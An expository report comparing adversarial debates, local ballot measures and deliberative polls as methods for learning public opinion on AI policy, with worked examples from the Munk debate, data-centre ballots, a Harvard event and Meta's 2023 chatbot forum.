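# Adversarial debate and structured deliberation as ways of gathering public views on AI policy

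## Two ways of asking the public about AI policy

Public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) means asking ordinary people what rules they want for the technology. Governments, AI companies and campaign groups usually do this by commissioning opinion polls. Two other types of consultation require more of participants. In adversarial debate, two sides argue for and against a proposition, and an audience or electorate votes. In structured deliberation, organisers choose a group of people by lot, who study the subject and discuss it together before they answer.

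### What polls show about AI, and where they stop

Surveys show that Americans are wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute in Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with randomly recruited samples and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one.

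The exact percentages are less solid than the direction, because they depend on which answers a poll offers. Roser notes that when the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of respondents took it and only 9% chose the positive answer. When Quinnipiac University asked about harm and good, 34% expected AI to do more good. A "not sure" option also matters. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% chose "not sure" and 63% answered "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 2% said "too slowly".

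Pollsters can test for the effects of wording. A larger difficulty is that the answer "too fast" doesn't show which policy a respondent prefers. Someone who gives it could want compulsory testing, a licensing system, an outright ban or no new law at all. Many respondents also know little about AI. In March 2026, 53% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it. Political scientists call this rational ignorance, because one person's opinion has so little effect on policy that studying the subject is hardly worth the time. For that reason, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes conventional polls as a record of "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines".

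Opinions of this kind can shift when a question states a cost that respondents would otherwise have to guess. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

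Pollsters can put some of the missing information into the questionnaire. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults about a specific rule. Any new AI program that makes decisions with significant effects on people, for example about loans, jobs or health insurance, would have to pass tests run by the government or an approved third party before general use. Respondents read a briefing and then five arguments for the rule, alternating with five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, so in every pair at least four respondents in ten found both convincing. At the end, 79% favoured the rule and 20% opposed it.

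That is much closer to a usable answer than "too fast", but it still has gaps. The sample came from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and Roser excluded all such polls because they can go badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on Pew's randomly recruited panel. The pollsters also asked what respondents thought of the rule only once, after they had read the arguments, so the result can't show whether the reading changed anyone's mind. And each respondent read alone and could not question an expert, hear how the rule might affect somebody else, or propose a better one.

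### The formats

In a binary adversarial format, two sides argue for and against one fixed proposition, called the motion, and an audience or electorate chooses between them. The motion is worded so that it can only be accepted or rejected.

In a stage debate, the audience usually votes on the motion on arrival. Speakers for each side then make opening statements, rebut one another, take questions and close, and the audience votes again. A side's swing is the change in its share of the vote, and in many debate series the side with the larger gain wins, even if most of the room still disagrees with it. The 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat followed this pattern. A ballot measure puts the motion to an electorate, as in the recent local votes on data centres in the United States. The campaign lasts weeks or months, without a moderator or equal speaking time, and people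 vote only once.

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *From Clicks to Consensus*. Organisers invite a random sample of perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people. From those who accept, they pick between about 30 and 200 by stratified random selection, a lottery with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts and interested parties and question them. They then deliberate in small groups and in full session, usually with a neutral facilitator, before delivering a result.

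The main kinds of mini-public differ in what they produce and in scale. A citizens' assembly meets over several days and writes and votes on recommendations. People often call a smaller one a citizens' jury. In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University originated in 1988, members answer the same questionnaire before and after discussion, and nobody asks them to agree on anything. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* uses records that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had collected up to 2020. In these records, citizens' assemblies averaged 90 members and almost 19 days of meetings over 47 weeks, juries 34 members and about four days, and deliberative polls 226 members and less than two days. Organisers apply the names loosely, and Česnulaitytė reclassified five "citizens' assemblies" in Britain and Canada as juries because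 of their design.

### One question, four procedures

The Maryland group's rule on testing can show how each format would treat the same subject. The wordings below are illustrations.

| Format | What organisers would ask | What they would get back |
|---|---|---|
| Stage debate | "AI programs that make high-stakes decisions should have to pass a test before release." For or against? | Vote shares before and after, and the swing |
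| Ballot measure | Shall this law on the testing of AI programs take effect? Yes or no? | One total, which passes or defeats the law |
| Deliberative poll | How acceptable is compulsory testing, from 0 to 10? How acceptable are these related proposals? | Ratings from before and after discussion, with no joint statement |
| Citizens' assembly or jury | What, if anything, should the government require before an AI program decides on loans, jobs or benefits? | Written recommendations, with the level of support for each |

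The methods differ most in the question they put to the public. Somebody who wants tests for programs that decide on welfare benefits, but not for those that sort job applications, cannot say so in a debate or at the ballot box, and can do so in a deliberative poll only if the organisers included the item. Members of an assembly can write the distinction into a recommendation themselves, but their answer may be long and full of conditions, and harder for a legislature to adopt whole than a yes or a no.

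The people answering also differ. A stage debate draws those who buy a ticket or tune in. A ballot measure is open to every eligible voter, but many don't vote. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), a study of online deliberation about climate policy, argues that a good stratified sample is likely to be more representative than a low-turnout referendum. It also discusses an objection from the philosopher Cristina Lafont. If the members of a mini-public change their minds as they learn, the millions who did not take part may disagree with the outcome and not feel that it represents them, whereas voters who lose a referendum at least had a vote.

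In a debate or a campaign, information reaches people through advocates, who choose whatever helps their side and rely on their opponents to supply the rest. Organisers of mini-publics try to balance the material in advance, which gives them a good deal of power over it. Participants in a mini-public also do much of the talking themselves, whereas the audience at a debate mostly listens, and voters in a referendum may discuss the measure with nobody, or only with people who agree with them.

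The method of counting can alter a result. In the Maryland survey, respondents rated the testing rule from 0 to 10 before they chose to favour or oppose it. While 70% rated it above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", 79% favoured it. So at least nine percentage points of that majority came from people who had rated the rule no better than tolerable, and a yes-or-no count doesn't distinguish them from people who rated it highly. Assemblies differ in the thresholds they use. According to Česnulaitytė, most decide by majority vote, often with a minority report attached, while Kyi and colleagues write that organisers often pass on only recommendations with more than 75% support.

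The last point of comparison is uptake, meaning what the body that asked for the public's view does with the answer. A successful ballot measure can become law, while nobody has to act after a stage debate. Mini-publics mostly advise. The OECD's outline of the process ends with the public authority responding to each recommendation and giving its reasons, but doesn't require the authority to comply.

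Debate and deliberation overlap. Debates contain information, sometimes a lot of it, and deliberation includes argument. Deliberative polls put competing experts in front of the participants, and assembly members argue among themselves. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes assembly members in Snohomish County, Washington, disagreeing over whether the county should drop an AI system at an error rate of 15% or closer to 5%. Some procedures combine the two. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, which Česnulaitytė records only in the United States, about 22 randomly chosen citizens spend four or five days on a coming ballot measure and write a statement of the key facts and arguments for voters, who then vote yes or no. The formats differ in whether the proposition is fixed from the start and whether the people who decide have to reason with one another.

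### What to compare

Three outcomes allow a comparison between the formats: how far opinions change, what happens to polarization, and how well informed the resulting judgements are.

If a share *a* of participants comes to support a proposal and a share *b* stops supporting it, the net change in support is *a* − *b*, and the gross change, which counts everyone who switched, is *a* + *b*. In a 2009 deliberative poll on civil-service careers in Porto Alegre, Brazil, reported by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, support for productivity as a basis for pay rises went from 69% to 71%, a net change of two points. The published totals could mean that only 2% of participants changed their minds. They could also mean that 60% did, if 29% gave up the idea and all of the 31% who had not supported it came round. A debate's swing is also a net figure, and organisers who collect two anonymous votes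 cannot work out the gross change because they cannot match each person's first answer with the second.

Polarization also has two forms. Attitude polarization is when opinions on an issue move further apart or towards the extremes. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* measures the reverse by checking whether the average positions of Democrats and Republicans move closer together, which can happen when both parties shift or only one does. This measure would miss a shift by both parties to the same extreme, because the gap between them would still close. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party on a scale from cold to warm. People can dislike each other less after a discussion even if they disagree as much as before.

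A person's judgement is well informed if they know the facts of the subject and the main reasons on each side, including the drawbacks of the option they prefer. Researchers test for this by asking factual questions, or by counting the reasons people can give for their own view and for the opposing one.

All three outcomes need to be measured against a control group, because opinions also change outside the event, and those on AI have changed a great deal. According to Roser, Americans more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one in 2026. Researchers therefore recruit a control group of people who answer the same questionnaires but do not take part, and subtract the change in their answers from the change in the participants' answers. If support for compulsory testing rises by ten points among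 the members of a mini-public and by six among the controls, the estimated effect of the event is four points. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, a sample of 962 people deliberated on climate and energy, while a separate sample of 661 from the same randomly recruited panel only filled in the questionnaires over the same weeks of 2021. The Stanford lab also used control groups when it ran *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* in 2025.

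A control group of this kind lets researchers measure the combined effect of the briefing and the discussion, but not the effect of each. Stocker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), in *Deepening, Bridging, and Moving Minds in Stressful Times*, ran survey experiments on pandemic policy and found that, where society was not extremely polarized, exposure to information was enough to change opinions, regardless of the style of communication. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers need another group that receives the information but does not discuss it.

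Even a change of opinion that clearly results from the event does not show that the deliberation was good. The Stanford lab presents the shifts in a deliberative poll as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. That reading depends on why people changed their minds. They may have learned something, but they may also have followed a confident speaker, gone along with the majority at their table, or absorbed a slant in the briefing. Someone who hears the best case against their view and keeps it, now with better reasons, shows no change. In *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, Maier and Bächtiger (2024) report an experiment on political rights for foreigners with almost 300 German citizens, which included a short online deliberation. Participants who already held negative views tended to become more sceptical. Yet those who deliberated also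 commanded a wider range of arguments and reasoned about them in a more complex way. Judging the exercise only by the direction of the change would have missed this improvement.

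## Stage debates and yes-or-no ballots on AI

In a scored debate, the side that produces the larger swing in audience opinion wins. The Munk Debates, a series based in Toronto, held a well-documented debate of this kind about AI on 22 June 2023.

### The Munk Debate, step by step

Organisers first set the motion. In Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), it was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning a threat to human survival. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it.

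According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it in the first vote, held before the speeches. The organisers also asked audience members whether the debate might change their minds, and 92% said yes. The moderator later called this a possible record for the format.

Each speaker then had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by a short rebuttal. After about 40 minutes of open discussion, the speakers gave closing statements. Von Wendt, who admitted siding firmly with Bengio and Tegmark, thought the debate was fair.

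The voting system failed in the hall during the second vote, so the organisers asked people to vote by email instead. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61% for and 39% against at the end of the video. The organisers later published a different tally of 64% for and 36% against, which a reader copied into the comments under the post.

Munk Debates reports that the opponents won with a three-point swing. Some accounts, including Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, give the swing as four points. Rounding can explain the difference, since shares of 67.4% and 63.6% round to 67% and 64% but are 3.8 points apart. Either way, nearly two-thirds of the voters still supported the motion even though its opponents won.

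### What the swing leaves out

Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had "changed their opinions". That is the smallest share that fits the totals, and the real one could be far higher. If the same people voted both times, support for the motion would fall from 67 in every 100 to 64 if three people abandoned it and nobody joined, but also if 30 abandoned it and 27 joined.

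| What happened, per 100 voters | Left the motion | Joined the motion | Changed sides in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in one direction only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The same proportion of each camp moved | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Heavy movement both ways | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| The most movement possible | 36 | 33 | 69 |

The second row, where the same proportion of each camp switches, shows a bias in the scoring. If 9% of each camp changes sides, the motion loses six points and gains three, because its camp was twice as large. The opponents win by three points even though both teams converted the same proportion of the people who disagreed with them. If a motion starts with a share *p* of the vote and a fraction *x* of each camp switches, its support changes by −*x*(2*p* − 1). That is a loss whenever *p* is above one half, so the team that starts behind has an advantage. It also has more room to gain: Bengio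 and Tegmark could have gained at most 33 points, and their opponents 67.

The side that started ahead also lost in The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*, where 900 people considered whether the truth would survive AI. At the start, 68% thought it would. The pessimists, Jaron Lanier and Nicholas Carr, won after persuading 23% of the audience to switch to their side. If that is a net figure, the optimists finished on 45%, and the pessimists must have been more persuasive that night. The optimists had more supporters to lose, but equal rates of switching would explain the drop only if 64% of each camp had changed sides, which is implausible. If the 23% instead counts everyone who moved to the pessimists' side, the final result depends on how many people went the other way.

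A debate can appear to change opinion when it hasn't, if supporters and opponents return second votes at different rates. Suppose that 1,000 people attend, that 670 support the motion and 330 oppose it, and that nobody changes their mind. The organisers then ask for a second vote by email, and 70% of the supporters reply but 80% of the opponents do. The second count is 469 to 264, so support appears to fall from 67% to 64%, as it did in the Munk debate. This doesn't show that the Munk swing happened this way, but von Wendt pointed out that the number of replies was unknown, and given that uncertainty, a three-point change is too small to show that opinion shifted.

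A swing is also easy to fake. Someone who wants the opponents to win can vote for the motion on arrival and against it at the end. Three such people in every 100 would have produced the whole Munk swing. There is no sign that anyone did this in Toronto, but nobody could detect it from two anonymous totals. The temptation is greater when the audience includes organised supporters of one side.

Some debate series let people vote "undecided", so one side can win by persuading undecided voters without converting any opponents. Vice describes an earlier American debate on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence", in which online viewers could also vote. At the start, 30% supported the motion, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. One audience member abstained at the start because she didn't know much about the subject.

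Other results have no baseline, so they don't show whether the speakers changed anyone's mind. Open to Debate's *Politico "Playbook PM"* reports that an audience in the Hopkins Forum series, polled at the end of the evening, voted 62% to 21% against the idea that AI will make work obsolete.

### What the motion leaves out

Even a perfect count of the votes would not give a policymaker a full answer, because the motion's phrase "poses an existential threat" does not specify a probability. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun thought it was as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Audience members who thought the chance was 2% had to decide for themselves whether that amounted to a threat, so two people with the same estimate could have voted differently.

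The two opponents of the motion also disagreed with each other. LeCun accepted that AI more capable than humans was possible and argued that people would keep it under control. Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future and thought the discussion drew attention away from present harms. Two people could therefore vote against the motion and still want different policies. One who agrees with Mitchell may want strict rules on the AI systems already in use, while one who agrees with LeCun, who argued for open-source development, may want few restrictions on research.

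Debates about AI are often about predictions, such as whether AI threatens human survival, whether truth will survive it, or whether it will make work obsolete. People who agree on a prediction can still disagree about the law. An organiser can choose a motion closer to policy. Manzi, in *Unmuted's Political Pulse*, describes a December 2025 debate on whether the states should control AI regulation. A vote on that motion is more clearly useful to a legislator, although it shows only which level of government people would trust with the rules, not what the rules should contain.

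### Harvard and Dallas, 2026

An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 shows how much more organisers can learn by matching each person's answers from before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first spoke for about 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments gathered beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The event was not a pure debate, because nobody on stage had the job of winning the opposite case. Soares, the main speaker, is also one of the study's two authors.

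The survey asked attendees to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven probability bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", rather than answering yes or no. About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered before the event and 113 after it. The polling was anonymous, but the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

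Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same band. In all, 35 people (39% of the group) changed bands, and upward moves outnumbered downward ones by 23 (26% of the group). A vote on a motion would have shown much less change. If everyone who put the risk at 40% or higher had counted as a yes, support would have risen from 57% to 65%.

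In the matched answers, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. People with different levels of familiarity had started from similar estimates, so newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. A likelier explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments, but ten experts are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

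The meaning of this shift is less certain. Attendees' confidence rose along with their estimates, most of all among newcomers, and Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But a persuasive one-sided talk would produce the same pattern whether or not its argument was sound, and the survey had no questions on what people had learned. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report a higher risk after a talk that argued for one. The study also had no control group. Since the news is unlikely to have changed much in an hour, the most useful one would have been a second audience that heard an equally able speaker argue the opposite case.

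The Harvard figures also indicate the size of self-selection, which affects every event that people choose to attend or pay for. Most debates have no comparable figures. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with identical wording and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI advanced a good deal between the surveys, but a gap of more than 50 points between the audience and the university's own undergraduates is hard to explain by timing alone.

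A debate in Dallas on 9 September 2026 drew its audience from one part of the political spectrum. Forum, an event series for the American right, brought together Joe Allen, a critic of AI, and the investor Joe Lonsdale. Smith (2026) reported the outcome under the headline *AI loses a Dallas debate*, which gives no margin. Allen told what Smith describes as a hard-right crowd that a data centre was an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants", a line that suited that audience but might have lost votes with another. The result shows that an attack on AI can succeed among committed conservatives, which fits the AP-NORC finding that a majority of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. It is weak evidence of which rules they would accept.

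### The data-centre ballots

A ballot measure avoids several of these problems because nobody buys a ticket, a single vote decides the matter, and there is no reward for a false first answer. Local governments can control where companies build data centres, the large computing sites on which AI systems run, and in 2026 American voters used ballot measures on this part of AI policy. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 local contests on 3 November. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them and in all six local votes earlier in the year.

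| What voters decided on | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month pause | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who seek tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
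| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Change of land use that would allow data centres | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for a village's negotiations with a data-centre company | 1 | Defeated |
| Review requirement for certain developments, including data centres | 1 | Defeated |

The last row is the exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down the stricter option.

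That result is very consistent, but it isn't an estimate of national opinion. In Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the 41 contests were in Ohio, including four in the town of Wilmington, and another seven were non-binding votes in Illinois. Measures reach the ballot where a project or campaign already exists, so the places that voted probably felt more strongly about data centres than the places that didn't. The direction of the result does match the Politico poll, in which only 37% of respondents said they would support a new data centre in their area.

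The figure of 40 also combines very different decisions. A full ban and a six-month pause both count as limits, although some people who voted for a pause may expect to approve a data centre once it ends. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a rule requiring developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. That is closer to a condition for accepting a data centre than to a refusal. Wilmington residents voted on whether to rezone residential land for industry, and a resident could vote no to keep the area residential without holding any view on AI.

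A yes result shows that a majority of those who voted preferred the measure to the existing situation, but not why. Supporters of a ban may worry about electricity bills, water, noise, the loss of farmland or AI itself, and a council that wanted to meet their concerns would need to know which. The result also doesn't show whether voters would have preferred a different measure. Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. Someone who agreed with the principle but would have set the electricity limit at 100 megawatts could not say so on the ballot.

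Leaving an option off the ballot can produce a result that most voters like less than the missing option. Suppose a town could choose a ban, strict conditions on building, or no new rules. Of every 100 voters, 35 most want the ban, 40 want conditions, and 25 want no new rules. If the ban is the only measure on the ballot, 25 of the 40 who want conditions vote for it and 15 vote against it, so it passes by 60 to 40. The vote is valid, but if those who want no new rules prefer conditions to a ban, 65 of the 100 would rather have conditions than the measure that passed.

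It is difficult to establish how much the campaigns informed these voters, because even a large majority doesn't show whether voters were well informed. Researchers would have to test the same voters on the facts and on both sides' arguments early in the campaign and again at the end. It should have helped that residents can judge a proposal for a particular piece of land without understanding how an AI system works, and that they have reason to care about the answer. But one side may be unable to afford to make its case. The Maryland pollsters could make sure that every respondent saw arguments for and against the testing rule, whereas a voter may see leaflets from only one side. A Citizens' Initiative Review tries to fill that gap by having a small panel write a statement for voters.

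Ballots, however, offer mass participation and legal force, which panels lack. Mass participation meets Lafont's objection to mini-publics, since even residents who lose have had the chance to vote. As for legal force, 32 of the 41 measures were binding, so voters decided the law or the local plan themselves and did not have to persuade a council to respond. An assembly that wrote a better-designed rule for Grove City would still have needed somebody to adopt it.

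These votes have force only on questions that can reach a local ballot. A town can refuse a building permit, but it can't decide whether an AI company must test its models before release or who pays when a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. So many votes have been about data centres partly because local voters have power over land use. The results don't show what voters think of AI as a whole, because nobody asked them about it.

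### When AI systems do the persuading

Debates and ballot campaigns both reward whoever persuades more people, so it matters who is best at persuading. Fortune (2019) reported that IBM's Project Debater, a system that assembled arguments from 400 million published articles, faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco in February 2019. The audience judged that Natarajan had narrowly won.

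AI systems have since overtaken champion debaters, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The conversations were private text chats between two parties, not stage debates. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

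The human side included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

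Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to reduce the AI's lead by coaching the debaters, 43 of whom returned for two four-hour sessions with a new tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. In an analysis covering both experiments, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

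Hackenburg and colleagues favour the amount of information as the explanation. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Because there are just 13 averages, the difference between those figures is only suggestive, but participants' ratings are consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

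This finding is troubling for a format that declares the more persuasive side the winner. If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, a debater who wants the largest swing should make as many claims as possible and has little reason to make them accurate. Stage debates do have a safeguard that the experiments lacked, because an opponent who knows the subject can challenge a false claim in front of everyone. How well that works depends on time, since refuting a claim usually takes longer than making one. A speaker with a two-minute rebuttal cannot deal with twelve claims.

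Equal speaking time is a different kind of safeguard. It limits both sides to the same length and to the speed of speech. When the researchers put similar limits on the AI, it only matched the best humans. A debate in which an AI system spoke for one side might therefore be closer than the headline result suggests, although voice, humour and standing with an audience also matter on stage, and the researchers did not measure them.

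Ballot campaigns have no such limits. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle and that some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. In a contest over data centres, a developer or a national campaign group could use a well-informed AI to exchange messages with every resident for as long as they kept replying. A small local opponent might be unable to afford this, or AI might be cheap enough to let it finally compete. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. But the participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and few voters will spend 14 minutes exchanging messages with a campaign.

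The experts who address a mini-public can also be persuasive, and a slanted briefing could do as much damage as a slanted campaign. But the experts win nothing by persuading members, and members can question them and discuss what they heard afterwards.

Most of the persuasion had worn off when the researchers surveyed people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, about ten months after most of them had their conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Debate organisers take their second vote minutes after the closing statements, when an effect of this kind is likely to be near its peak, so a swing may reflect opinions that many in the audience will not hold a year later. Fading matters much less for a ballot campaign, because the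 effect only has to last until election day, and the ban or permit remains in force even after voters return to their earlier views.

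## Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll, like a scored debate, measures opinions before and after the event, but no side wins. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 such polls. The best known are from its America in One Room series on national politics, and several recent ones have been about AI.

### From the invitation to the second questionnaire

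Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a forum on AI chatbots with the lab in October 2023, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers at each stage of recruitment, which makes the forum a good example of the procedure.

A deliberative poll should begin with a random sample of the population, but for this one the polling firm YouGov drew people from its opt-in panels and weighted the results to match each country's population. In the United States it surveyed 4,082 adults, of whom 1,357 said they were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 968 of these to the event and put the other 389 in the control group. Of those invited, 393 took part and completed the second questionnaire, about one in ten of the adults first surveyed. In the control group, 238 people completed it.

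Chang and colleagues are too confident in concluding that the weighted results apply to the general population. The American weights covered age, gender, education and race, but people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from the rest of the population in other ways. Almost 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after its release, which was probably well above the national share. Comparing participants with controls can't show whether the participants were representative, because the controls had also said they were interested. A better test would compare participants with the two-thirds who were not interested.

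The participants then received briefing materials on 38 proposals, including whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot and whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships. The materials gave background information and arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee had checked them. Many of the experts on the panel that later answered questions were also committee members, so the panel was not a fully independent check on the briefing. If the committee overlooked an argument, its members may have overlooked it again on the panel.

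Participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups of about ten. These discussions alternated with full sessions in which experts with competing views answered questions written by the groups. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who developed the lab's online platform, describe how this usually works in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). In the last 15 minutes of a group discussion, each member submits one question. The group ranks the questions, improves the wording of the most popular ones and chooses two. With 30 groups, the panel would receive 60 questions, so software can group similar ones and pick a representative set, either in a participant's own words or in a version written by AI.

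Letting groups question experts partly makes up for the organisers' control of the briefing. If the briefing omits the drawbacks of a safeguard, a group can ask about them, and experts who disagree with one another are more likely to challenge a convenient answer. Participants then answer the questions from the first questionnaire again.

### Why nobody has to agree

A deliberative poll is meant to estimate what individual members of the public would think if they had studied the subject. Informed people can still disagree, and requiring consensus would hide their disagreement. Suppose 20 groups of ten people each contain six supporters of a proposal and four opponents. If every group had to give one answer and the minority gave way, all 20 groups would back the proposal, even though private questionnaires would show 60% support.

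Seeking consensus also puts pressure on people who disagree. The lab's rules for moderators therefore forbid a show of hands. Gelauff and colleagues explain that the online platform holds only anonymous votes on procedure, such as whether to move to the next topic. Some social pressure remains because participants hear what everyone else thinks, but nobody has to defend a final answer in front of the group.

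Participants do not have to change their minds. Chang and colleagues point out that those who kept their opinions had heard the counterarguments, so their final answers deserve attention too.

### Separating the event from the news

As a formula, the comparison with a control group is:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

In the 2023 forum, the share of Spanish participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6%. Suppose the share among the controls rose from 66% to 69% over the same period. The estimated effect would then be (74.6 − 65.8) − (69 − 66) = 8.8 − 3 = 5.8 percentage points. If the controls had not changed, it would be 8.8 points.

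| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used ChatGPT or similar: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

The columns on chatbot use show why the subtraction matters. Chang and colleagues, who also reported these figures, attribute the increases to the deliberations. An invitation to discuss chatbots is certainly a good reason to try one, but chatbots were spreading quickly in 2023, and some participants would have tried one that autumn anyway, though the change among participants can't show how many.

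The formula assumes that the participants would have changed as much as the controls if they had stayed at home. Random assignment makes this plausible, and *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of how discussion reshuffled opinions in Meta's forums, describes the assignment as random. But the two groups then dropped out at different rates. In the United States, 41% of those invited to the event completed it, while 61% of the controls completed a second questionnaire, which was all they had to do. If those who turned up were more curious about AI, or more willing to change their minds, the estimate would be too high.

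Gelauff and colleagues report on a Norwegian experiment on AI in the public sector that avoided this problem by comparing two groups that deliberated on different subjects. Members of both groups had been willing to give up the time, so the groups differed only in what they had discussed.

The large number of questions also makes false positives likely. Chang and colleagues call a change statistically significant if a change of that size would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 38 proposals in four countries, there are 152 comparisons, so about eight would pass this test even if no opinions had shifted. Small changes that barely pass, such as the 4.6-point rise in positive views of AI in the United States, are therefore weaker evidence of a real shift than the 8.8-point rise in Spain, which passed a much stricter threshold.

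### What the chatbot forum found

After the discussions, participants in all four countries had a more positive view of AI. Yet of all the questionnaire's statements about chatbots, the one that gained the most agreement was that they replicate biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in both Spain and the United States. People can evidently learn about a drawback and still come to like a technology more, perhaps because a specific fault worries them less than a vague one.

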